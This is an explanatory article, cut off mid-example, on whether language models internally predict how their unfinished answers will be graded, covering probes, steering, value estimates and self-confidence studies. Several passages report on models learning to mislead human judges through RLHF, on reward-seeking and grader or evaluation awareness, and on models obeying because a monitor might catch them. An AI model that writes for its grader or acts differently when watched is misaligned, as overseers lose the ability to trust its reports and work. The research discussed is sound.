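# Do language models internally predict how their unfinished answers will be judged?

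## What it would mean for a model to predict its own grade

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers train these models partly by scoring their finished answers, and users, test suites and other models continue to score their answers after training. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have asked whether a model internally predicts its score while it is still writing an answer. The question also matters for safety. If people could read such a prediction, they might be able to stop a bad answer early. But the prediction might also help a model tailor its answers to its graders, whether or not the answers are good.

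### Hidden states and probes

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a token that marks the end. A rollout is one complete continuation from a given point. Because the draws are random, two rollouts from the same point can reach different answers.

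Between the incoming text and the outgoing probabilities lie some dozens of layers. At each layer the network holds, for each token, a list of numbers (often several thousand), which researchers call the hidden state or activation. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer adds to this list and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, write the step as

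h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ. The attention term (Attn) brings in information from other tokens. The MLP term, a small network inside the layer, transforms each token's list on its own, starting from h′_ℓ, the state after attention has made its addition. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), earlier research has shown that this running sum holds information beyond the prediction of the next token. In a model that writes text, attention looks only backwards, so the hidden state at token 200 depends on the first 200 tokens and on nothing later. Whatever it reveals about the end of the answer is a forecast.

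A probe is a small classifier or regressor that reads such a forecast from the model's hidden states. To build one for correctness, a researcher has the model answer many questions, saves the hidden states along the way, and marks each finished answer right or wrong. The researcher then fits the probe to predict the mark from the saved state, without changing the model. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes ŷ = g(W·h + b), where W·h + b is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state h plus a constant b, and the function g can turn the result into a probability.

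Researchers prefer simple probes because a complicated one may compute the property itself from partial information in the data. To check for this, they can fit the same probe to random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. Hidden states from the same chain of reasoning closely resemble each other, so *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) splits the data by question so that no chain contributes states to both the training and test sets.

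The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a random positive case, e.g. a correct answer, a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ordering yields 1. Accuracy is misleading when one outcome is rare. In the chain-of-thought study just mentioned, only 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B were positive cases on average, so a probe that always output "negative" would have an accuracy of 83% but an AUROC of only 0.5, because it has learned nothing.

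AUROC can be computed for any score, not just a probe's. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, therefore gave the test transcript the higher score in roughly 89 of 100 random pairs containing one transcript of each kind.

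An AUROC reflects only the order of the scores, so a probe could rank every answer perfectly and still put the chance of success at 0.9 when it is really 0.3. A high AUROC across many questions may also mean only that the probe picks out easy questions. To show that the probe responds to the answer itself, researchers have to compare several attempts at one question, or several points in one attempt.

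### Steering and ablation

Barez and colleagues warn that a hidden state can hold information that is left over from earlier processing and that no later layer uses. A probe changes nothing in the model, so researchers have to alter that information to find out whether the model relies on it.

In steering, they add a direction v to the hidden state while the model writes:

h̃ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. The direction v can come from the weights of a linear probe. Perhaps more often, researchers average the hidden states over two sorts of text, such as passages where the model is doing well and passages where it is doing badly, and take the difference. If steering along v shifts the model's behaviour in the expected way, that is evidence that the direction causally influences the behaviour.

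Ablation removes information instead. With a probe whose weights form the vector w, a researcher can compute

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which deletes the part of the hidden state that lies along w and leaves the rest alone. A cruder version sets selected numbers to zero. If the model then does worse at a task, the deleted part probably mattered for it.

Ablation and steering can both mislead. A network often stores the same information in several places, so an ablation with no effect does not prove that the model doesn't use it. An ablation with a large effect may have damaged something else, so careful researchers also delete random directions or numbers for comparison. Steering can disturb several features at once, and a direction that works on one task may fail on another.

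### How a verdict becomes reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and code, the grader can be a deterministic program, such as the symbolic verifiers and unit-test suites in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026). For tasks with less clear-cut answers, it may be a person, a second language model, or a reward model, which is a network trained to imitate people's ratings. The numerical score the grader gives the finished answer is called the reward.

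*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes how a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, uses that number. The training program samples a group of answers to one question and credits each answer with its reward minus the group's average. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are right and earn 1, while the other 60 are wrong and earn 0. The average is 0.40, so each right answer gets a credit of +0.60 and each wrong one gets −0.40. Every token in an answer receives the same credit, so a good proof that ends in a slip of arithmetic gets −0.40 even for its correct steps.

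The reward goes to the training program, which uses it to change the model's weights, so the next answer comes from a slightly different network. The model does not receive the reward as input. If its hidden states contain a forecast of the reward, that forecast arose as a by-product of training.

### Value and TD error

The group average of 0.40 is also an estimate of the value of the starting point. Value is the average final reward to expect if the model continues from the text so far:

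V(s) = E[final reward | text so far, s]

When a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, value equals the probability of success, as *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states. Value depends on the model and the grader as well as the text. For example, a strong model may still reach the correct answer after a passage that would lead a weaker one to fail.

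The change in value from one step to the next is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ_t = V(s_t) − V(s_(t−1))

(Some definitions multiply the newer value by a discount factor, which is 1 here.) Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, estimate both quantities by brute force. They cut an answer at its paragraph breaks, sample fresh rollouts from each cut and count the successes. An invented case with 100 rollouts at each point might look like this:

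| Text so far | Correct rollouts out of 100 | Value | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | 40 | 0.40 | |
| After a good first paragraph | 70 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| After a mistake in the second | 10 | 0.10 | −0.60 |

The starting value and the TD errors add up to the current value (0.40 + 0.30 − 0.60 = 0.10). If the answer ends up wrong, as it probably will, the remaining TD errors must add up to −0.10. Values estimated from rollout counts are noisy. With 100 rollouts, the standard error on the value of 0.40 is about 0.05, so a jump of 0.30 is far larger than chance would explain. With ten rollouts, the standard error would be about 0.15, and the same jump could well be chance.

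The estimate of 0.10 is calculated outside the network, by sampling 100 rollouts and counting the results. It is an open question whether the hidden state just after the mistake already contains something close to that number. Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that it does, since in an idealised form of reinforcement learning the best choice of words and the value of each position are mathematically linked.

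### Expected correctness and expected approval

Now suppose that the grader can't check the reasoning properly and tends to pass answers written in confident prose, and that it passes 60 of those last 100 rollouts. At least 50 of the answers it passes are wrong. The unfinished answer's expected correctness is still 0.10, but its expected approval, the chance that the grader will score the finished answer well, is 0.60. If this grader supplies the reward in training, V(s) is also 0.60, because value is based on expected reward, whether or not the answer is correct.

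A probe learns to predict whichever label it is trained on. At this point in the answer, a good probe for correctness should output about 0.10 and a good probe for approval about 0.60. On many ordinary questions the two labels agree, so a probe for one will seem to measure the other as well. Only cases where the labels differ can show which one the probe tracks. When the grader is an exact checker of the final answer, the labels always agree, so an experiment that uses only such a checker cannot show whether a model tracks correctness or approval.

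Training can increase human approval of a model's answers without making them much more correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the answers of two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training in which the reward approximates human ratings. The share of answers that people approved rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on questions about long passages, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on programming, while correctness barely changed. The models were weak by today's standards, and the judges had only three minutes for a question and ten for a program, so the size of the gap may be different in other settings.

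Automated judges have biases too, though tone has a fairly small effect on them. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models pairs of answers to factual questions, one right but hesitant, the other wrong but assertive. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 92% and Gemma 4 26B A4B 93%. When the wrong answer had invented citations and the right one was plain, the figures fell to 79%, 71% and 51%, the last close to chance. The imaginary grader that favors confident prose is therefore an exaggeration, at least for factual questions of this sort, but a grader that is misled by false authority about half the time is realistic.

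### Three claims and the evidence each needs

At least three claims, ranging from "the hidden state predicts the grade" to "the model is writing for the grade", are easy to confuse.

The weakest claim is that an outsider can decode the forecast. Probing is enough to support this claim, provided the probe is tested on fresh questions and passes the checks described above. In the worked example, the probe's output would drop from about 0.70 to about 0.10 at the mistake, but the model might continue its answer as if it had made no mistake.

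A stronger claim is that the model uses the forecast, and testing this requires steering or ablation. For example, a researcher could steer the hidden state after the mistake back towards what it looks like when the work is going well. If the model then continues where it would otherwise have stopped to check its work, the forecast plays a part in that decision. This would not show that the model is working towards a good grade, since a model that rechecks its work when it is likely to be wrong may be tracking only the problem.

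The strongest claim is that the model chooses its words to get a good grade. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking, and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. ("Belief" is shorthand for information in the model that guides its behaviour.) The paper points out that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward at all. Training with the grader in the example might just teach a model to write confidently.

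A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, so observing their behaviour isn't enough to tell them apart. Researchers have to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. If a model starts writing hesitantly after coming to believe that the grader prefers hesitant prose, the grade it expects may be influencing what it writes. But the model might also infer that users prefer hesitant prose and write that way for their sake. Højmark and colleagues control for this possibility by giving the grader and another party, such as the user, opposite preferences.

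This last kind of evidence can be gathered without looking inside the network. It can show that a model writes for its grader without showing that the model keeps a running estimate like V(s). The model could act on a simple belief about what the grader likes and never compute a probability of passing.

### Awareness of graders and of tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's representation that it is being tested and not in real use. Li and colleagues measure a model's ability to tell the two apart, not its tendency to act on the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) separates what a model represents internally about being evaluated from what it says or does about it.

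Grader awareness is a representation, spoken or unspoken, that the output will receive a grade, or of what the grader wants. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes a model that obeys the user because a monitor might catch it if it did not. That model is reasoning about oversight, which it can do without forming a view on whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. A model may also correctly recognise that it is in an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction.

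In its safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic further divides grader awareness into nominal awareness, where the model only notes that a grader exists, and exploitative awareness, where the model considers how the grader will interpret its actions.

Predicting a particular verdict is different from knowing that an answer will be judged or what the judge likes. A student taking an exam knows that someone will mark it, and may know that the examiner likes diagrams, without having any idea what the mark will be. Conversely, a network could estimate well whether a proof will work out without representing a grader at all.

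### Seven groups of experiments

The evidence comes from seven groups of experiments, which differ in what they measure and which of the three claims they can test. The most direct experiments stop a model partway through an answer and ask it how likely it is to succeed. Others train probes on hidden states to predict, before the model has written its answer, whether the answer will be correct. Xu and colleagues look for a few individual numbers in the hidden state, which they call neurons, that track value and TD error, and then set some of them to zero. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) constructs a single direction in Qwen3-8B that is meant to show whether the current approach is likely to work, and steers the model along it. Other experiments use a model's assessment of its own answers to train it. Anthropic searched a version of Claude Mythos 5 for unspoken reasoning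 about graders, mainly with natural language autoencoders, which translate hidden states into short text descriptions. Højmark and colleagues changed what training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 believed about their grader and recorded whose preferences the checkpoints then followed.

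## Asking a model to judge its own partial answer

The simplest way to look for a forecast is to ask the model for one. This requires no access to hidden states, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret. In the first experiments of this kind, researchers asked models about finished answers or about questions the models had not yet started to answer.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied two such estimates in models of up to 52 billion parameters. For P(True), they had a model answer a question, showed it the question and answer again, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the chance, predicted before any answer exists, that an answer sampled from the model will be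 correct.

Estimates are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers rated at 70% are right. Without examples in the prompt, the models' P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. With 20 worked examples, it became fairly well calibrated. The examples improved the AUROC less, which suggests that the models could already rank their answers to some extent and that the examples mainly corrected the scale of their estimates.

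P(IK) required training. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the network, with an extra output attached, to predict the share that were correct. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. It transferred unevenly to other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of completing stories. P(IK) was low for nearly every LAMBADA question. Its Brier score there, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from always guessing 50%. When the training also covered LAMBADA and two other tasks, the AUROC on LAMBADA rose to 0.853.

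P(IK) might reflect only how hard a question is for any model. To check, the researchers compared two models of equal size trained on different text. On questions that only model A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B answered correctly, the averages were 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. P(IK) therefore carried some information about each model's own abilities, but each model's average was only about six percentage points higher on the questions it alone answered correctly than on those only the other model did.

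Another test came close to asking the model partway through its answer. The researchers gave it a GSM8K problem with part of a worked solution, and P(IK) generally rose as they revealed more of the solution. Wrong solutions also raised it, but less than correct ones did.

### Would starting over give a better answer?

Manvi, Singh and Ermon (2024), in *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute*, asked about the model's own unfinished responses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model, to answer "Yes" or "No" to the question "Would you do better if you started over?" The score for a response is the probability of "No" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". It is meant to estimate

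P( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ≥ −ε )

where x is the prompt, y is the current response once finished, y′ is a fresh response to the same prompt, and r is a rating. Two responses tie if their ratings differ by no more than ε. The score is therefore the chance that the current response will win or tie against a new attempt.

For training data, the researchers took 50,000 prompts from real chatbot users and sampled pairs of responses from Llama itself. ArmoRM, an existing reward model trained on about a million preferences or ratings, scored both responses in each pair. About 40% of the pairs tied. The researchers labeled winning and tied responses "No" and losing responses "Yes". They then added copies of the responses cut off at random points, each with the label of the full response. The same opening can lead to a win or a loss, so the best a model can do with a partial response is to output the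 probability of each label.

This score differs from value. Suppose an exact checker grades the answers, the model solves the problem from scratch 40% of the time, and its current attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding after a mistake. Restarting helps only if the current attempt fails and the new one succeeds, which happens with probability 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36. A perfectly accurate score would be 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, even though the current attempt will probably fail. On a problem the model can never solve, a perfectly accurate score would be 1, because restarting wouldn't help.

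Manvi and colleagues first used the score to choose the best of 16 finished responses. On AlpacaEval, where an automatic judge compares responses with GPT-4's, this raised the win rate from 21.2% for a single response to 33.8%. Choosing with ArmoRM instead raised it to 36.3%. On GSM8K, using the score raised accuracy from 84.2% to 91.0%.

The score can also be used to decide when to stop sampling. When the model generated responses until one scored above a threshold, it reached 89.2% on GSM8K with an average of 1.2 responses per question. This was 74% of the gain from using 16 responses. Part of the gain came from making the first response less random. Without that change, the model reached 88.0% with an average of 1.4 responses, while a stopping rule based on ArmoRM's ratings gave 86.9% with the same number.

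Early pruning is the test that bears most directly on unfinished answers. The model started 16 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt, scored them after 64 or 128 tokens, and finished only the most promising. If it finished more than one, it used the same score to pick the final response.

| When the choice was made | Win rate, 1 of 16 kept | Win rate, 4 of 16 kept | Win rate, 8 of 16 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
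| At the start, at random | 21.2% | 29.1% | 31.4% |
| After 64 tokens | 25.3% | 31.2% | 33.4% |
| After 128 tokens | 28.3% | 33.2% | 33.8% |

Keeping four responses after 128 tokens cut the average number of tokens per prompt from 7,259 to 3,220 and lowered the win rate by only 0.6 points. The single-survivor column gives the clearest evidence of a forecast, because its scores are based only on the opening. Choosing one response after 128 tokens, a little over a quarter of the average full length of about 454, captured 56% of the possible gain. All 16 responses answered the same prompt, so the gain can't have come just from differences in how easy the prompts were.

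The labels came from a reward model, ArmoRM, so the trained score predicts ArmoRM's ratings. The improvement on GSM8K shows that high ratings and correctness overlap in school maths, but the experiment included no cases chosen to separate them. The score may also rely partly on stylistic features that ArmoRM rates highly and that appear early in an answer.

The researchers also trained this ability into the model. When they asked the original Llama the same question about its finished responses, its choices won only 24.4% of the time on AlpacaEval and reached 86.7% on GSM8K. They don't report testing the original model on unfinished responses. Their results show that a small model can learn to make this forecast, which is weak evidence that models form it without such training.

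### Stated confidence in current models

Two groups have asked models without special training to estimate their chances of success partway through coding tasks. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten OpenAI and Claude models after every tool call, such as running a command or reading a file. All ten overestimated their chances. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC, a measure of how well their estimates distinguished success from failure, rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting level. Most of the OpenAI models got modestly better at distinguishing the two as they worked.

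In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder tasks and had a second copy of each model judge the attempt at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. GPT-5.2-Codex stayed near chance, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.53. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 0.49 to 0.64, while Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Claude's average confidence dropped from 58% to 17%, but it dropped slightly more on attempts that succeeded, so the drop didn't help identify failures. It is unclear why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other. The prompts differed, and Kaddour and colleagues told the judging model to consider signs of confusion. Their AUROCs are imprecise because they used only 100 tasks.

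An estimate made partway through can be right because the task is easy or because this particular attempt is going well. *CALIBER* (2026) similarly distinguishes a reasoning model's confidence before thinking that it can solve a question from its confidence afterwards that its answer is correct. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to measure the two separately. He trained Qwen2.5-7B to state, at each step of simulated household tasks, the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. Over the first three steps, the AUROC across all tasks rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, depending on the reward. But the model had learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and when Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, he found no reliable improvement. In a second text game, the AUROC within tasks did rise, by 0.07 over the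 first three steps.

Hathidara also found that a predictor using only the step number and output length reached AUROCs of 0.787 to 0.855 on recorded attempts. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a forecast that only lowers the predicted chance of success over time can look accurate if the test mixes early and late steps.

Current models do better on finished answers to short questions, though they vary widely. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.103. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, whereas its predecessor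 mostly overestimated its chances on coding tasks. A correction fitted to one kind of task could therefore make the stated probabilities less accurate on another.

### Stored beside the answer or computed on request

When a model states its confidence in an answer, it may have assessed the answer while writing it or only when asked. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. Their prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a newline, and a request to rate the answer. Each position in the prompt can draw only on itself and earlier text, so the hidden state at the newline cannot depend on the request. If changing that state changes the rating, the model must have stored something relevant there before it processed the request.

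The researchers replaced the newline's hidden state in a question where the model had high confidence with the one from a low-confidence question. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed, and the opposite swap raised it. Control swaps between questions with similar confidence had much smaller effects. Swaps at the next token did not transfer confidence. Steering at the newline also changed the stated confidence.

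Kumaran and colleagues then blocked attention between particular tokens. In a short version of the prompt, stopping the last token before the rating from attending to the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control. Stopping the same token from attending to the newline changed it in about 21%. In a longer prompt, blocking attention to the newline had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the many tokens in between. The results favor storage and retrieval, but the effects were partial, and they acknowledge that other routes contribute.

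The stored signal also contains more than the answer's token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the newline's hidden state explained a further 38%. Stated confidence still predicted correctness slightly less well than the average token probability alone, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

These answers were complete and usually only a few tokens long. The prompt also began by telling the model it would see an answer it had given before, which might have encouraged it to assess the answer. A test on Magistral Small, a reasoning model, is closer to the case of an unfinished answer. Probes predicted the confidence the model would eventually state increasingly well up to the last token of its reasoning. But that stated confidence may not reflect whether the model was right.

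### What a spoken estimate reveals about an internal one

If a model's estimate picks out the better of two unfinished answers to the same question, the model can extract useful information from the text so far, but it may not have done so while writing. The request adds tokens, and the network does new computation on each of them, so the model can assess its own draft much as it would assess someone else's, as the second copy did in the coding experiments. Kumaran and colleagues could argue for a stored signal only because they changed the hidden states, since the ratings alone would have been consistent with either a stored signal or a new assessment made after the request.

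However, a model that estimates its accuracy poorly may still hold the information needed for a better estimate. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found that the hidden state just after an answer helped predict whether the model would detect an error, even after they accounted for its stated confidence. The same state predicted which errors the model could correct, and nothing in the model's visible behaviour did. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence in three open-weight models. The two directions were orthogonal, so moving the hidden state along one doesn't change its position along the other. Asking the models to reason and state a confidence at the same time made their calibration worse.

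The wording of the request can also shift a model's estimates without making them more informative. When Kaddour and colleagues told GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs before rating finished code, its estimates fell by 0.11 on code that worked and by 0.12 on code that failed. Training could have a similar effect, since a model rewarded for high self-grades may learn to inflate them.

Models do act roughly in line with the confidence they state. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of paid programming jobs, with a penalty for failure, and asked for both a probability of success and a decision. The stated probabilities were too high, but the decisions were roughly what a rational agent would choose given those probabilities. An internal estimate may guide both the number and the decision, or the model may write down a number and then act consistently with it.

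## Probes that read correctness before the answer is written

A probe reads hidden states that the model produced while writing, so nobody has to ask the model to judge its answer, which could prompt a new assessment. Several groups have found that probes can predict whether an answer will be right well before the model writes it, and sometimes before it writes anything. It is harder to tell what these probes are detecting, because a probe that only recognises hard questions will also predict many failures.

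### Intermediate answers in a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write a long trace of working before their final answer, in which they often reach an answer, doubt it and try again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used these intermediate answers to get many labels from each trace. They studied QwQ-32B and five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are Llama and Qwen models trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), AIME (a harder maths contest) and KnowLogic (synthetic logic questions).

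The researchers split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively", which usually marks a new line of reasoning. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, picked out the answer in each chunk and compared it with the true one. The researchers merged any chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 1,000 MATH problems yielded 6,259 chunks, 77% of them with a correct answer.

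They then took the last-layer hidden state e at the final token of each chunk and fitted a small network to compute

p = σ(ReLU(e·W₁ + b₁)·W₂ + b₂)

where p is the predicted chance that the chunk's answer is correct, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The training weighted the two labels to make up for the surplus of correct answers. In 15 of the 24 combinations of model and problem set, the search over settings chose a plain linear probe.

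On new problems from the same set, the probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B had AUROCs of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. Probes for larger models generally did better. The probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored above 0.9 on AIME, though that test had only 104 chunks from 25 problems.

Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by size and averages the gaps between each group's average prediction and its share of correct answers. The ECE was 0.10 or lower in 21 of the 24 combinations and never above 0.14. Accuracy was a poorer guide to a probe's quality, since the probe for QwQ-32B on GSM8K was 83% accurate even though it labelled almost every answer as correct.

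The model has already written the intermediate answer by the end of a chunk, so these probes check an answer rather than forecast one. To test forecasting, Zhang and colleagues used earlier paragraphs in each chunk. They labeled every paragraph with the correctness of the next intermediate answer and trained a probe on the hidden states at the paragraph ends, using R1-Distill-Llama-8B and MATH.

Accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of the chunk. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through, 10 points lower halfway and still 5 points lower at 95%. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths. Calibration improved sooner. The expected calibration error (ECE) was highest at the first paragraph, fell sharply, and reached its minimum of 0.03 about 60% of the way through.

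The early accuracies look weak compared with the 77% that always answering "correct" would score if the test chunks resemble the training chunks. But the weighted training gives up some accuracy to catch more of the wrong answers, so AUROC is the better measure, and it also rose towards the end of the chunk. The probe can therefore predict correctness to some extent from the early paragraphs, but it does best when the answer is almost written.

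### Transfer and early stopping

If a probe detects a general signal of correctness, it should also work on problems unlike those it was trained on. The table shows how the probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B transferred, with AUROC first and ECE in brackets.

| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
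| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Probes trained on GSM8K or MATH did almost as well on the other dataset. On AIME they still ranked the answers fairly well, but their probabilities were far off, perhaps because this model gets most intermediate answers right on the easier sets and most of them wrong on AIME. A probe trained on GSM8K was close to chance on logic questions. Transfer also varied between models, and for QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of only 0.55 on GSM8K.

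Zhang and colleagues then used the MATH probe to decide when R1-Distill-Llama-8B should stop reasoning. They ended each trace at the first intermediate answer whose predicted chance of being correct passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, accuracy was 88.6%, the same as without early stopping, and the traces were 19% shorter. At 0.85, they were 24% shorter and accuracy was 88.2%. At 0.80, accuracy was 87.4%, whereas stopping after a fixed number of chunks gave about 82.5% for a similar number of tokens.

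The researchers conclude that these models encode correctness but fail to use it. The saving shows that the model often kept working after reaching a correct answer that an outside observer could have recognised. But the model might be using the same signal and stopping only at a higher level of certainty.

### Predictions made before the first word

Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, started earlier, at the last token of the prompt. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B solve problems step by step from three datasets: AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), olympiad problems, and exercises from Chinese schools. For each model and dataset, they selected 10,000 answers for training and 1,000 for testing, half of them correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They trained probes on the hidden states at the last prompt token and after each tenth of the answer.

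For comparison, they trained BERT, an older and much smaller text classifier, to make the same prediction from the words alone. Each cell below gives the probe's accuracy, then BERT's, in percent.

| Model and problems | Before the answer | Halfway | At 90% | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 60.0 / 53.5 | 60.1 / 53.5 | 65.7 / 51.7 | 69.4 / 50.6 |
| Llama, olympiad | 76.4 / 69.1 | 76.5 / 67.4 | 73.8 / 67.1 | 75.9 / 66.9 |
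| Llama, school | 69.1 / 66.2 | 67.2 / 64.3 | 68.9 / 61.1 | 70.9 / 62.4 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 64.7 / 60.1 | 65.1 / 63.7 | 67.4 / 68.1 | 80.2 / 71.8 |
| Mistral, olympiad | 71.8 / 68.8 | 74.2 / 68.6 | 75.5 / 68.6 | 75.9 / 69.6 |
| Mistral, school | 67.1 / 65.5 | 67.8 / 64.8 | 67.6 / 67.8 | 71.4 / 68.5 |

On Llama's olympiad answers, the probe was as accurate before the answer began as after it ended. If the probe were tracking the solution's progress, its accuracy should have risen as the solution was written. In four of the other sets, most or part of the jump in accuracy came in the final tenth, when the answer itself appears. BERT's results show that the wording of the question already reveals a good deal about whether the answer will be correct. On Mistral's AQuA answers, BERT outperformed the probe between 60% and 90% of the way through. When Mistral was making a mistake there, it often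 wrote that the answer options must contain an error, and a text classifier can detect such remarks.

Predicting success is also different from having the answer ready. Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama and told it to answer immediately. On the school exercises, the answer it gave 30% of the way through matched its eventual answer only 37% of the time. On the olympiad problems, the answers matched only 57% of the time, even when it was interrupted 99% of the way through.

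The model's state at the end of the prompt can hold information about the question's general difficulty or about the model's own abilities. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on about 4,000 contest problems with results from secondary-school students. Linear probes recovered the difficulty for students with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's own success rate with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. Still, the probes for the model's success predicted its failures better than the students' results did, so they captured something specific to the model.

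Predictions from the prompt got worse when the model reasoned for longer. For gpt-oss-20b, going from low to high reasoning effort raised accuracy on maths from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may have remained in a form that a linear probe can't detect. On programming problems, simple text features also predicted correctness well. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, word frequencies in the prompt gave an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.81 for the linear probe.

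### How far difficulty alone can take a probe

Suppose a model answers 100 test questions once each, and gets 90% of the 50 easy questions right and 10% of the 50 hard ones. The expected results are as follows.

| | Right | Wrong | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 45 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Hard questions | 5 | 45 | 0.10 |

The probe in this example detects only whether a question is easy or hard. Pairing each of the 50 right answers with each of the 50 wrong ones gives 2,500 pairs, and the AUROC is the share of these that the probe ranks correctly, counting ties as half. In 45 × 45 = 2,025 pairs, the right answer is to an easy question and the wrong one is to a hard question, so the probe ranks them correctly. In 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, the right answer is to the hard question, so the probe ranks them incorrectly. The remaining 450 pairs are ties because both questions are easy or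 both are hard. The AUROC is therefore (2,025 + 225) / 2,500 = 0.90.

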